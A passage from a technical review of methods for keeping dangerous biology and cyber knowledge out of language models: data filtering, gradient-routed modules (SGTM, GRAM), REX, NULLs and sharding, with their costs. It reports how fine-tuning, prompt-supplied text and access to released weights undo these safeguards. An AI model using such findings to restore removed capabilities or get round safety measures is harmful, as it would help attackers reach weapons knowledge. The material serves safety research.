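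The gap doesn't show how dangerous either model is. The researchers trained the full model only until it passed 50% on the original benchmark, so it was weak itself, and a comparison can't reveal the loss of an ability that neither model has. A high score also doesn't amount to expertise. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) found in *Mark, Don't Erase* that Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, answered 79.2% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly when given the answer options and 42.7% without them. The questions also cover facts, while making a weapon takes laboratory skill and planning.

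The test also suits this filter well, because the papers that supplied the filter's terms include those the experts used to write the questions. A developer guarding against real threats has no comparable list of sources, and could miss dangerous material that no benchmark covers.

### Never learned or only suppressed

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they regarded as the best existing safeguard of its kind. Circuit breaking trains small additions to a finished model so that dangerous text produces internal activations unrelated to the original ones, while harmless text produces nearly the same activations as before. Before any attack, the two safeguards worked about equally well, though circuit breaking did better on multiple-choice questions and filtering did better on cloze questions.

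The researchers fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles not focused on biology. This quickly undid the circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions. WikiText evidently doesn't teach the answers, or the filtered models would have improved too. The knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models must therefore have been in their weights all along.

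In practice, suppression is easier to undo than ignorance. Suppressed knowledge is still in the model, and almost any further training may disturb whatever blocks access to it. A model that never learned a subject has to learn it from text that contains it.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on such text, making two passes through the 24,453 papers, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack better throughout than models protected by circuit breaking, even though the benchmark was based on those same papers. Circuit breaking worked better than filtering against only one kind of tampering, direct changes to the models' internal activations, and only on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this tampering taught the models tricks for answering such questions.

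O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as resistant to up to 10,000 steps of further training. Maiwald and colleagues interpret 10,000 steps as the amount of training that restores the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50. Both interpretations are consistent with the filtered models being more than ten times as resistant as models with earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues themselves point out that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

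Teaching the models falsehoods didn't strengthen the safeguard. The researchers had a language model rewrite the papers with wrong information and added the altered versions to the final phase of training, but the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions often rose. Even false biology may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### Filtering whole documents or single tokens

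In the same year, Anthropic's researchers ran paired training experiments, removing documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that this cut performance on WMDP questions by 33%, with no significant drop on their tests of harmless abilities. That percentage is based on the model's margin above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Accuracy itself fell by about three points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, and the model knew little even without filtering. By the same relative measure, O'Brien and colleagues' filters cut performance by 42% to 50% on the stricter multiple-choice questions.

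Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier that sorts test documents well can still filter training data poorly. Of the classifiers they tested on documents written by language models, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. But when they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. So a developer can't judge a filter only by how well it sorts labelled examples, and also has to train a model on the data it lets through.

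Dropping whole documents is also crude, because a few relevant sentences can sit in an otherwise unrelated text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In one version, called loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The other version also replaces those tokens with a blank marker.

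For the same drop in performance on medicine, filtering tokens hurt performance on biology less than filtering documents did. Rathi and Radford measured the effect on medicine by estimating how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For their largest models, the figure was about 30 times less with document filtering and more than 7,000 times less with token removal. The second figure probably relies on extending a trend line, because their smallest model took only about 870 times less computing than their largest, assuming the usual rule that computing grows with the square of model size.

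Token filtering also lowered performance on more ordinary measures. The largest model trained on the filtered data scored near chance on two medical exams. Its free-form answers to health questions were correct at most a tenth as often as those of the model trained on unfiltered data.

### The effect of model size

Rathi and Radford found that the gap between full and filtered models widened as the models got larger. Anthropic saw the same trend in its experiments with removable modules, which used models with up to 5 billion weights. Maiwald and colleagues also found it in protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights and tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations.

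| Kind of protein | Gain from smallest to largest, full models | Gain from smallest to largest, filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The numbers are gains in rank correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Filtered models still improved on viruses as they got larger, but more slowly than models trained on all the data. The widening gap is therefore good evidence that the data matters, but it doesn't show that a very large filtered model would stay below some fixed level of danger. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that the trend reverses, because very capable models might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

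An average drop in performance can also hide areas where filtering had little effect. In the largest protein model, most of the drop was in predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the filtered model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as the unfiltered one (a difference of 0.018).

When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the model lost ability mainly on those families. This is encouraging for partitions, because knowledge is easier to divide among shards when it comes mainly from data about its own subject.

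### How much relearning it takes

Filtering can be undone with little training in absolute terms, which makes its relative gains look much smaller. Glarou and Jaggi, who also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, fine-tuned filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Their largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the text of a dozen papers.

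They then added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made some of the removed medical documents less probable. This raised the requirement more than twentyfold, to 2.1 million tokens. RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the target subject, raised it only about 1.5-fold.

| Experiment and largest model | Sign of recovery | Fine-tuning text | Approximate computing cost |
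|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | Answers to WMDP-Bio questions | Up to 305 million tokens | $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion weights | Prediction of viral proteins | Up to 1.3 billion tokens | $47 to $79 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only, 1 billion weights | Prediction of medical papers | 0.1 million tokens | Less than 1 cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression, 1 billion weights | Prediction of medical papers | 2.1 million tokens | 4 cents |

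The costs for Glarou and Jaggi's models are based on six operations per weight for each token and on the chip speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues used. Under these assumptions, one chip can undo the filter in about two seconds, and both the filter and the suppression in less than a minute.

The amounts of text in the first and third rows differ by a factor of 3,000, but probably not because O'Brien and colleagues' filter was 3,000 times better. The number of tokens needed for relearning means little without knowing which test defines success. A model can become good at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, well before it knows enough facts to answer questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions long after it had caught up at predicting medical text.

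The measured advantage of removing data depends just as much on the method it is compared with. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, document filtering withstood only 1.5 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as RMU, far below the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues measured over circuit breaking. Token removal withstood 13 times as many tokens as RMU.

It is unclear whether filtering is harder to undo in larger models. As Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models grew ninefold, the text needed to undo the filter fell slightly, from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens. Rathi and Radford found that undoing the filter took a smaller fraction of the original training in larger models, but Maiwald and colleagues found that it took a larger fraction in larger protein models.

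Suppression during training has a drawback for partitioning that these figures don't show. It still uses the dangerous documents to adjust the weights, even if only to push the model away from them. The developer therefore can't claim that no such document ever changed the model, and has to rely on tests again.

### Putting the missing text in the prompt

The main negative result in *Deep Ignorance* is that filtered models can still use dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the biothreat papers. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer from memory but anyone else could answer only with the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the full model.

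A search tool does this automatically by finding a passage and adding it to the prompt. A clean model with web access therefore lacks only the information the tool can't find. The test was easy, though, because each question was trivial for a reader with the right abstract. It shows that the filtered models could read a passage on an unfamiliar subject, but not that they could combine dozens of papers into a plan or work out why an experiment had failed. A lack of background might matter more for those tasks.

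A developer that runs the model on its own machines can limit what the search tool returns. Rathi and Radford also expect that an advanced model would have to reason at length about a subject it hadn't learned, which would give a monitoring program more text to inspect. Neither the search limits nor the monitoring helps once the weights are public.

Circuit breaking partly closes this gap. Models with both data filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt, so circuit breaking helps against supplied text even though it is fragile against fine-tuning. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

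### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

A model trained without dangerous data still needs to refuse some requests if it has a search tool, and Lee and colleagues argue that lacking the knowledge makes refusing harder. Their method teaches a model to give the dangerous answers after a special token that users never receive, and to refuse the same questions without the token. On Qwen2.5-14B, this cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 79.2% to 17.9%, while average accuracy on biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut WMDP-Bio accuracy to 1.9% but lowered the average to 47.9%, because the model also refused many harmless questions.

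Lee and colleagues also varied the share of dangerous answers in the training data that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that knew more about the dangerous subject tended to refuse more selectively (rank correlation 0.54 across 24 runs). However, the knowledge stays in the weights, and Lee and colleagues state that the method offers no protection against someone who has the weights.

Rathi and Radford got a seemingly opposite result when they trained models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model that had been trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the full model, with no notable rise in refusals on other questions. The model that had been trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

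Their explanation is that a model can easily learn to separate what it has trained on from what it hasn't. That is enough to refuse a whole subject but not to distinguish between topics within it, and their filtered models did struggle to tell neurology from infectious disease. So the two results may both be right. A model trained without virology data could probably learn to refuse virology questions in general, but it would have trouble judging which virology papers returned by a search are dangerous.

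## Experiments that confine dangerous data to removable parts of one model

Removable modules are meant to produce two models from a single training run, one with the dangerous knowledge and one without it. The model trains on both ordinary and dangerous text, but the training program limits which weights the dangerous text can change. After the developer deletes those weights, the model should behave like one trained on filtered data, provided the remaining weights learned little about the dangerous subject.

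### Gradient routing

After each prediction, the training program works backwards through the network to compute a gradient for every weight, which determines how far and in which direction the weight moves. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues showed in *Gradient Routing* (2024) how to make these updates depend on the text. For each data point and each connection in the network's calculations, the developer chooses a number, and the program multiplies the gradient flowing back through that connection by that number. In most of their applications, the number is 1, which leaves the gradient unchanged, or 0, which blocks it.

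Gradient masks control which weights a training example updates, without changing the model's prediction on that example. When the model trains on a virology paper, it can still use everything it has learned about grammar and chemistry to predict the text. But if the masks block updates to all weights except a reserved group, only that group changes in response to the paper.

### SGTM and missing labels

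In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined this into Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each position separately. SGTM reserves a few heads and a few neurons for the dangerous subject.

1. On text labelled as dangerous, the model predicts with all its weights, but the program updates only the reserved ones.
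2. On text labelled as harmless, the program sets the reserved weights to zero, so the general weights learn to work without them.
3. On text without a confident label, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

The original method blocked gradients as they passed back through the network. This distorted the updates to other weights and still let dangerous text change some of the general weights. SGTM computes all the gradients normally, then discards those for the general weights.

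Shilov and colleagues first tested SGTM by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the subject to remove. They withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories to imitate a classifier that misses dangerous documents. To measure how much the general weights learned from the unlabeled stories, they also trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish.

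With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled (144 million tokens), the SGTM model predicted Spanish after the deletion about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of these two token counts, called leakage, is 0.7% here. Leakage stayed below about 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the unlabelled stories stay in the training set and an ordinary model learns from all of them.

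These percentages may be too favourable. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words even if it retains some ability in Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results but not in the leakage figures. The SGTM model also predicted English somewhat worse than the filtered model did. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English score was about the same as the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

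Shilov and colleagues attribute the low leakage to specialisation that reinforces itself. Once labelled text has taught the reserved weights some Spanish, the model relies on them for Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish text mostly adjusts those same weights, an effect Cloud and colleagues had called absorption. To check this, Shilov and colleagues turned off all masking in a trained model and measured the size of the gradients relative to the weights. Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than English text did.

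The evidence for the general weights is weaker, since they received updates of similar size from both languages. Something other than size must explain why they learned so little Spanish, and Shilov and colleagues suspect it is the direction of the updates. They also took these measurements on a model trained with perfect labels, so the results don't show which weights learn from unlabelled text early in training, before the reserved weights have specialised.

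The second test used English Wikipedia and a model of 254 million weights, with biology as the subject to remove. Wikipedia's topic classifier gave each article only one label, so articles labelled medicine or chemistry still contained some biology. For comparison, other models were trained on filtered data. One filter removed only the biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. After the deletion, the SGTM model predicted biology text worse than either filtered model, and its performance on the three neighbouring subjects was between theirs. The paper gives both 5% and 6% as the loss in training efficiency on general topics.

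The SGTM model was also hard to retrain. It needed 92 million tokens of biology text to predict biology as well as an unfiltered model, which is about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the original training set. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 13 million. Part of SGTM's resistance may come from the model being slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that was equally good at general text, the two relearned biology at the same rate.

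### GRAM: one module for each subject

SGTM separates one subject from everything else. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in work at the company AE Studio with Anthropic. Every layer keeps its usual MLP, called the core, and gains a small extra MLP for each subject. The layer's output is the sum

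h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where E₁ is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. No learned router is involved, because the label of the training text decides which module is on.

- On general text, the program updates the core and all other shared weights. With probability p_cr, it also turns on and updates one randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.
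- On specialised text, the program turns on the matching module and always updates it. With probability p_as, it updates the shared weights as well.

The second rule matters for any guarantee. Anthropic summarises the method as freezing the shared weights while the model trains on virology, but p_as was 0.3 in the experiments on stories and 0.5 in those on dual-use subjects. The dual-use experiments also sampled virology text at three times its share of the data, so it updated the shared weights about 1.5 times as often as in ordinary training. If deleting the module still removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject, the module must have learned the specialised content first and left the shared weights little error to correct.

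Roland and colleagues measure success with a compute ratio. They record how an ordinary full model's loss on each subject falls during training and fit a curve to those losses. For any other model, they find the training step at which the full model had the same loss, then divide that step by the one that corresponds to the full model's final loss. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the subject as well as the finished full model, and 0.6 means it does as well as the full model did 60% of the way through training. A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean the model has 60% of the knowledge, because much of the improvement in predicting any text comes from learning general language.

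### Switching story topics on and off

The first test trained a model with 26 million weights on two million children's stories labelled with 48 topics. Four of the topics got their own modules. The table compares GRAM with three alternatives. Filtering trains a separate model for each configuration. The LoRA version trains a base model on general text only, freezes it, and trains a small adapter for each subject. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that pushes a finished model towards uncertain predictions on the removed subject.

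| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a frozen base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM scored very close to filtering on every measure. LoRA's lower scores on removed topics don't necessarily mean better removal, because LoRA also scored lower on general stories. DEMix, an older design that gives each subject a full-sized expert but has no shared core, scored only 0.25 on general stories. Each of its experts has to learn basic language separately, and some have very little text to learn from.

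In one sample, the prompt was the opening of a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home before dawn. GRAM continued it with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off. The story with the robots was still coherent, and robots were a reasonable guess from the word "whirring".

Adding modules weakened the separation only slightly. With 4 to 20 topics, the ratio for general stories stayed around 0.88, while the ratio for removed topics ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74 and tended to rise with more topics. The total amount of specialised text was fixed, so each module had less to learn from as more were added.

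### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second test used real text and a model with 800 million weights. The model trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised or proprietary codebase. Because the training data included general papers in the same format, a module couldn't appear useful merely by learning what a scientific paper looks like.

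GRAM and LoRA roughly matched filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, averaged over five configurations (all four modules off, or just one on). Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, repeating the data up to 200 times. This mostly restored what MaxEnt had removed, while GRAM and LoRA held up about as well as filtering. But half a million tokens is only 1.3% of the text on each subject that the full model was trained on, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

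The researchers also switched on all four GRAM modules at once, a combination the model had never trained with. Virology performance was the same as with the virology module alone. When they added all four LoRA adapters together, performance fell in every category. A developer who wants to give a customer both virology and cybersecurity would therefore prefer GRAM, although the published comparison covers only virology alone and all four subjects together. The researchers don't know why GRAM's modules combine better.

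A module can be partly turned on. Multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1 gave intermediate performance on its subject and left general performance unchanged.

### When half the labels are missing

In a separate test on a model with 400 million weights, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text. Filtering and LoRA had to treat all unlabelled text as general, while GRAM turned on and updated the core and every module for this text. After all the modules were deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its general performance was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99).

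GRAM can beat filtering here because the filter leaves half the dangerous text in the training data, so the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, a module that has already specialised in virology from labelled papers seems to absorb much of the knowledge in the unlabelled ones. This is the same explanation as for SGTM, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested it directly in GRAM. To make GRAM work here, they also had to shrink each module from 10% of the ordinary MLP's size, as in the main tests, to 1.25%.

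### Larger models

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training data with model size. They report results for the configuration that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects. At every size, GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering. The compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew, probably because small models improve mostly by learning general language, while larger models improve on a subject more by learning from text about it.

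These ratios compare each model with a full model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues found the same with filtered protein models.

The trend in relearning is even less reassuring. Larger models recovered less of the removed subjects, but the attack used half a million tokens at every model size. That was about 22% of the text on each subject in the full training set for the smallest model, and about 0.2% for the largest. Weaker recovery was to be expected because the attack was roughly a hundred times smaller relative to that text.

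Each result for the two largest sizes also comes from a single run. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they combined gradients. They had been oversampling the specialised text to compensate for a flaw in the earlier procedure, and they didn't reduce the oversampling after fixing the flaw. They believe GRAM would have matched filtering if they had.

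All these tests measure how well a model predicts text, not what it can do for a user. Every commercial assistant also needs later training, such as learning to follow instructions, and no one has worked out how to give a GRAM model this training without weakening the separation between its modules.

### REX: moving knowledge that a model already has

SGTM and GRAM require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) start with a model that is already trained and try to move its dangerous knowledge into parts they can delete. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks.

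1. In every layer, the program counts how often each expert processes dangerous text and how often it processes general text. It copies the eight experts with the largest difference to create new, removable ones, and weakens the originals.
2. Training then continues on both kinds of text. Dangerous text updates only the new experts, and general text only the old ones. General text can't use the new experts during this stage, and two extra terms in the loss teach the router to send dangerous text to them.
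3. The developer deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to suppress the dangerous knowledge that remains.
4. For later training, the developer reattaches the new experts, fine-tunes the whole model on ordinary instructions, and deletes them again before release.

The fourth step might solve the problem of instruction tuning. If the router sends anything related to biology to the removable experts, removing those experts should also remove whatever the model relearns about the subject.

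After step 3, Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, scored 32.4% on WMDP-Bio, and its MMLU score was 5.2 points below the original model's. Reattaching the experts raised the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points, to 80.8%, and the MMLU score by only 2.9 points. After 250 million tokens of fine-tuning on text without life-science material, the REX model's WMDP-Bio score had risen to 42.8%. With the best of nine unlearning methods, a more heavily tuned RMU, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

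Jin and colleagues also tested the steps separately, and the results show how much of the removal comes from the deletion alone.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Experts deleted, no suppression | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Suppression only | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| Experts deleted, then suppression | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same, fine-tuned with the experts reattached, then deleted again | 42.8% | 78.7% |
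| The same, fine-tuned without the experts | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Suppression only, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 82.0% |

Deleting the experts does remove some dangerous knowledge, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts from another model, Intern-S2, barely changed its score. But on Qwen3.5, deletion alone left the score at 62.9%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Suppression with RMU lowered the score by another 30 points, and fine-tuning without the experts brought it back to 63.0%. So a large part of the dangerous knowledge apparently stayed in the general weights, and RMU only hid it.

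This matters most for models released with open weights. The 42.8% result depends on the removable experts being attached during fine-tuning, and someone who downloads the released model doesn't have them. Their fine-tuning would resemble the run that ended at 63.0%, though that run started from a slightly earlier version of the model than a developer would release. On the cybersecurity questions, the corresponding figure was 35.9%, down from 57.6% for the original model, so the method may leave less dangerous knowledge in the model in that area.

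### NULLs: six million removable sources

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) makes every Wikipedia article removable, whereas GRAM has only a handful of modules. The paper's models, called NULLs, have 500 shared neurons in each MLP and a pool of 8,000 others called sinks. A random-number generator seeded with an article's title picks 100 sinks for that article. While training on the article, the model uses the shared neurons and those 100 sinks, and updates all of them without masking gradients.

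Interference between updates causes the separation. The shared neurons receive updates from every article, which tend to overwrite details that appear in only one article. An article's sinks receive far fewer conflicting updates, so they learn its details first, leaving the shared neurons little to correct. The shared neurons accumulate what many articles have in common.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on about six million articles. To simulate removing an article, they replaced its sinks with those of the most similar article. Facts found only in the removed article mostly disappeared, while facts that also appeared elsewhere survived, much as in a model retrained without the article. This would suit a publisher who wants an article removed, but removing single documents is a poor way to remove dangerous knowledge, because a method described in ten papers would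 survive the removal of any one of them.

The method also worked on a larger source, the seven Harry Potter books, which were treated as one cluster alongside 5,000 topic clusters of web text. With the books' sinks turned off, the model matched one that had never trained on the books, both in predicting their text and in resisting prompts optimised to extract it. It also relearned the books at about the same rate as that model, whereas fine-tuning reversed the effect of an unlearning method called NPO within ten steps.

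If the weights are released, an article's unused sinks are still in the file, and anyone who knows the title and the seeding rule can work out which 100 to turn on. Ghosal and colleagues mention setting sinks to zero permanently, but in their experiments they only left them unused. Each sink serves about 75,000 articles, so zeroing one removes a little of what the model stored from each. Zeroing the sinks of 300 separate articles would wipe out about 98% of the pool. To remove virology, a developer would therefore have to define it as one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle requests that don't match a predefined source.

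### How close a module comes to a separate training run

Filtering gives a structural guarantee for all the text that the filter caught. Most of these methods can't give the same guarantee.

| Method | Dangerous text that changes the weights left after deletion |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Only what the filter missed |
| LoRA adapters on a frozen base | Only what the filter missed |
| SGTM | Unlabelled text directly, labelled text indirectly |
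| GRAM | Labelled text in 30% to 50% of its batches, and all unlabelled text |
| NULLs | All of it |
| REX | All of it, before the method begins |

The indirect influence in SGTM arises on unlabelled text. The reserved weights contribute to the prediction while the general weights adjust, so the general weights adapt to something the model learned from dangerous documents. This breaks the guarantee under the stricter standard that S K and colleagues call causal exactness.

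LoRA adapters can hold specialised knowledge separately from a frozen base model. The base trains only on general text and never changes afterwards, so deleting the adapters gives back exactly the filtered model. In the dual-use tests, LoRA did about as well as GRAM, although Roland and colleagues caution that LoRA has an advantage when there is little specialised text. A developer with reliable labels can therefore have several configurations and a structural guarantee that the base never trained on the dangerous data, but the adapters combine poorly.

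GRAM could offer the same guarantee if both p_as and p_cr were zero, because the shared weights would then learn only from general text, with every module off. The published tests don't include a run with both at zero, but the tests on stories give some idea of how much performance would drop. Setting only p_as to zero lowered the ratio for kept topics from 0.95 to 0.88 and for general stories from 0.94 to 0.90. Setting only p_cr to zero lowered performance on general stories to 0.87 whenever a module was on.

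Letting shared weights learn from dangerous data also has benefits. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator that splits the caption of a rifle picture between two branches. A removable branch trains on "an assault rifle", and a shared branch trains on "a dark object resting on sand". In a test that treated 869 of 1,000 categories as unsafe, an ordinary model produced the unsafe object 67% of the time when prompted for it, and the model without its removable branch almost never did. Its pictures of permitted objects were nearly as good as the ordinary model's and clearly better than those of a model trained only on safe pictures. The improvement comes from what the shared branch learned about lighting and composition from unsafe pictures, so a developer who uses this method can't claim that those pictures had no influence on the remaining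 model. Useful background and dangerous methods are also much harder to separate in virology than in pictures like these.

Unreliable labels change the comparison, because filtered models and frozen bases are then also trained on the dangerous data that the classifier missed. GRAM removed more dangerous knowledge in that case, but the researchers had withheld labels at random, and Roland and colleagues list non-random errors as an open problem. A real classifier is most likely to miss dangerous papers that look unlike the ones it catches, and a module trained on the caught papers may be least able to absorb the missed ones.

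## What partitioning costs

The cost of a partition depends mainly on how much of the training a developer must repeat. Full training runs are a convenient unit for this cost, because leaving out a narrow dangerous subject makes a run only slightly cheaper.

### Four routes to several models

Suppose a developer wants to control access to n dangerous subjects separately.

| Route | Training runs | Runs for four subjects | Main assumptions |
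|---|---|---|---|
| A run for every combination of subjects | 2ⁿ | 16 | Reliable labels |
| One clean run, plus one run per subject | n + 1 | 5 | Reliable labels; nobody needs two subjects in one model |
| A clean base, with subjects added by later training | Slightly over 1 | 1.01 to 1.4 | Reliable labels; a model can learn a subject well at the end of training |
| One modular run | About 1 | About 1 | The modules stay separate at full scale and after later training |

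The first route provides a model for every combination of subjects, but the number of training runs doubles with each added subject and reaches 1,024 for ten. The second provides no model trained on both virology and cybersecurity, so a user who needs both has to switch between models. Adding a model trained on all the data would take a sixth run. A developer who wants only one model with none of the dangerous data and one with all of it needs two runs, regardless of the number of subjects. Anthropic considers even two runs prohibitively expensive for frontier models.

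The third route trains the general part only once. In the dual-use experiments of Roland and colleagues, each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text, so adding one subject to each of four copies of a clean base takes about 1% of a full training run. Building all 16 combinations separately means adding a subject 32 times, which takes about 8%. Developers often mix general text into this later training to preserve what the model learned earlier. With four general tokens for every specialised one, these figures rise to about 5% and 40%.

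A model may learn a subject less well if the subject is added only during fine-tuning. Researchers at the company DatologyAI tested this in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) with models of a billion weights and up to 200 billion training tokens. They pretrained some models on general text alone and others with a small share of specialised text mixed in from the start, then fine-tuned all of them on the specialised text. Models without the early exposure needed 1.4 times as much pretraining to predict chemistry text equally well, and 1.75 times as much for symbolic music. They also forgot more of their general knowledge during fine-tuning.

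If virology behaves like chemistry, the third route would take about 1.4 runs to reach equal skill, still far fewer than five. Roland and colleagues found little difference between adding subjects late and mixing them in, but they had only 40 million tokens per subject and warn that the methods' results may diverge with more. A developer could also split the run before pretraining ends. Training four subject models separately for the last 5% of the run would bring the total to about 1.2 runs.

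The modular approach costs about the same however many combinations the developer offers, and GRAM came close to matching separate filtered runs in tests of up to 5 billion weights. Modules needn't reduce general ability. Ghosal and colleagues' models, which have removable neurons for each source, averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, against 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. But Roland and colleagues expect a production version of GRAM to take significant engineering effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

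### Halving the data or withholding 1%

Sharding all the data lowers the quality of each model, because each learns from far less text. The total computing stays about the same, since training twenty models on a twentieth of the data each takes about as much as training one model of the same size on everything.

A scaling law gives a rough idea of the damage. It predicts a model's loss from its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated a widely used law whose original fit matched the data poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their version is

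L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The first term is the loss that no amount of training removes, the second is the loss from having too few weights, and the third is the loss from having too little data. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms add up to 1.974 nats per token. Reducing D changes only the last term.

As a cross-check, the table also uses a newer law with the data term 4964.42/D^0.4274, from *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* by Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026). The second row uses the share of documents that O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed, treated here as a share of tokens.

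| Data withheld from each model | Added loss, Besiroglu and colleagues | Added loss, Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 8.4% | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |
| 50% (two shards) | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 95% (twenty shards) | 0.150 | 0.083 |

Halving the data adds nearly 80 times as much loss as withholding 1% of it, and dividing it by 20 adds more than 500 times as much. By the first law, an added loss of 0.150 makes a model about as good as one trained with 2% of the computation, at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight. SISA's accuracy losses on images are consistent with this.

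The two laws give estimates that differ by a factor of about two, and Lovelace and colleagues fitted theirs to models of at most about a billion weights. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that such laws overestimate the benefit of additional data in very long training runs, so developers who train on far more than 20 tokens per weight may lose less than the laws predict.

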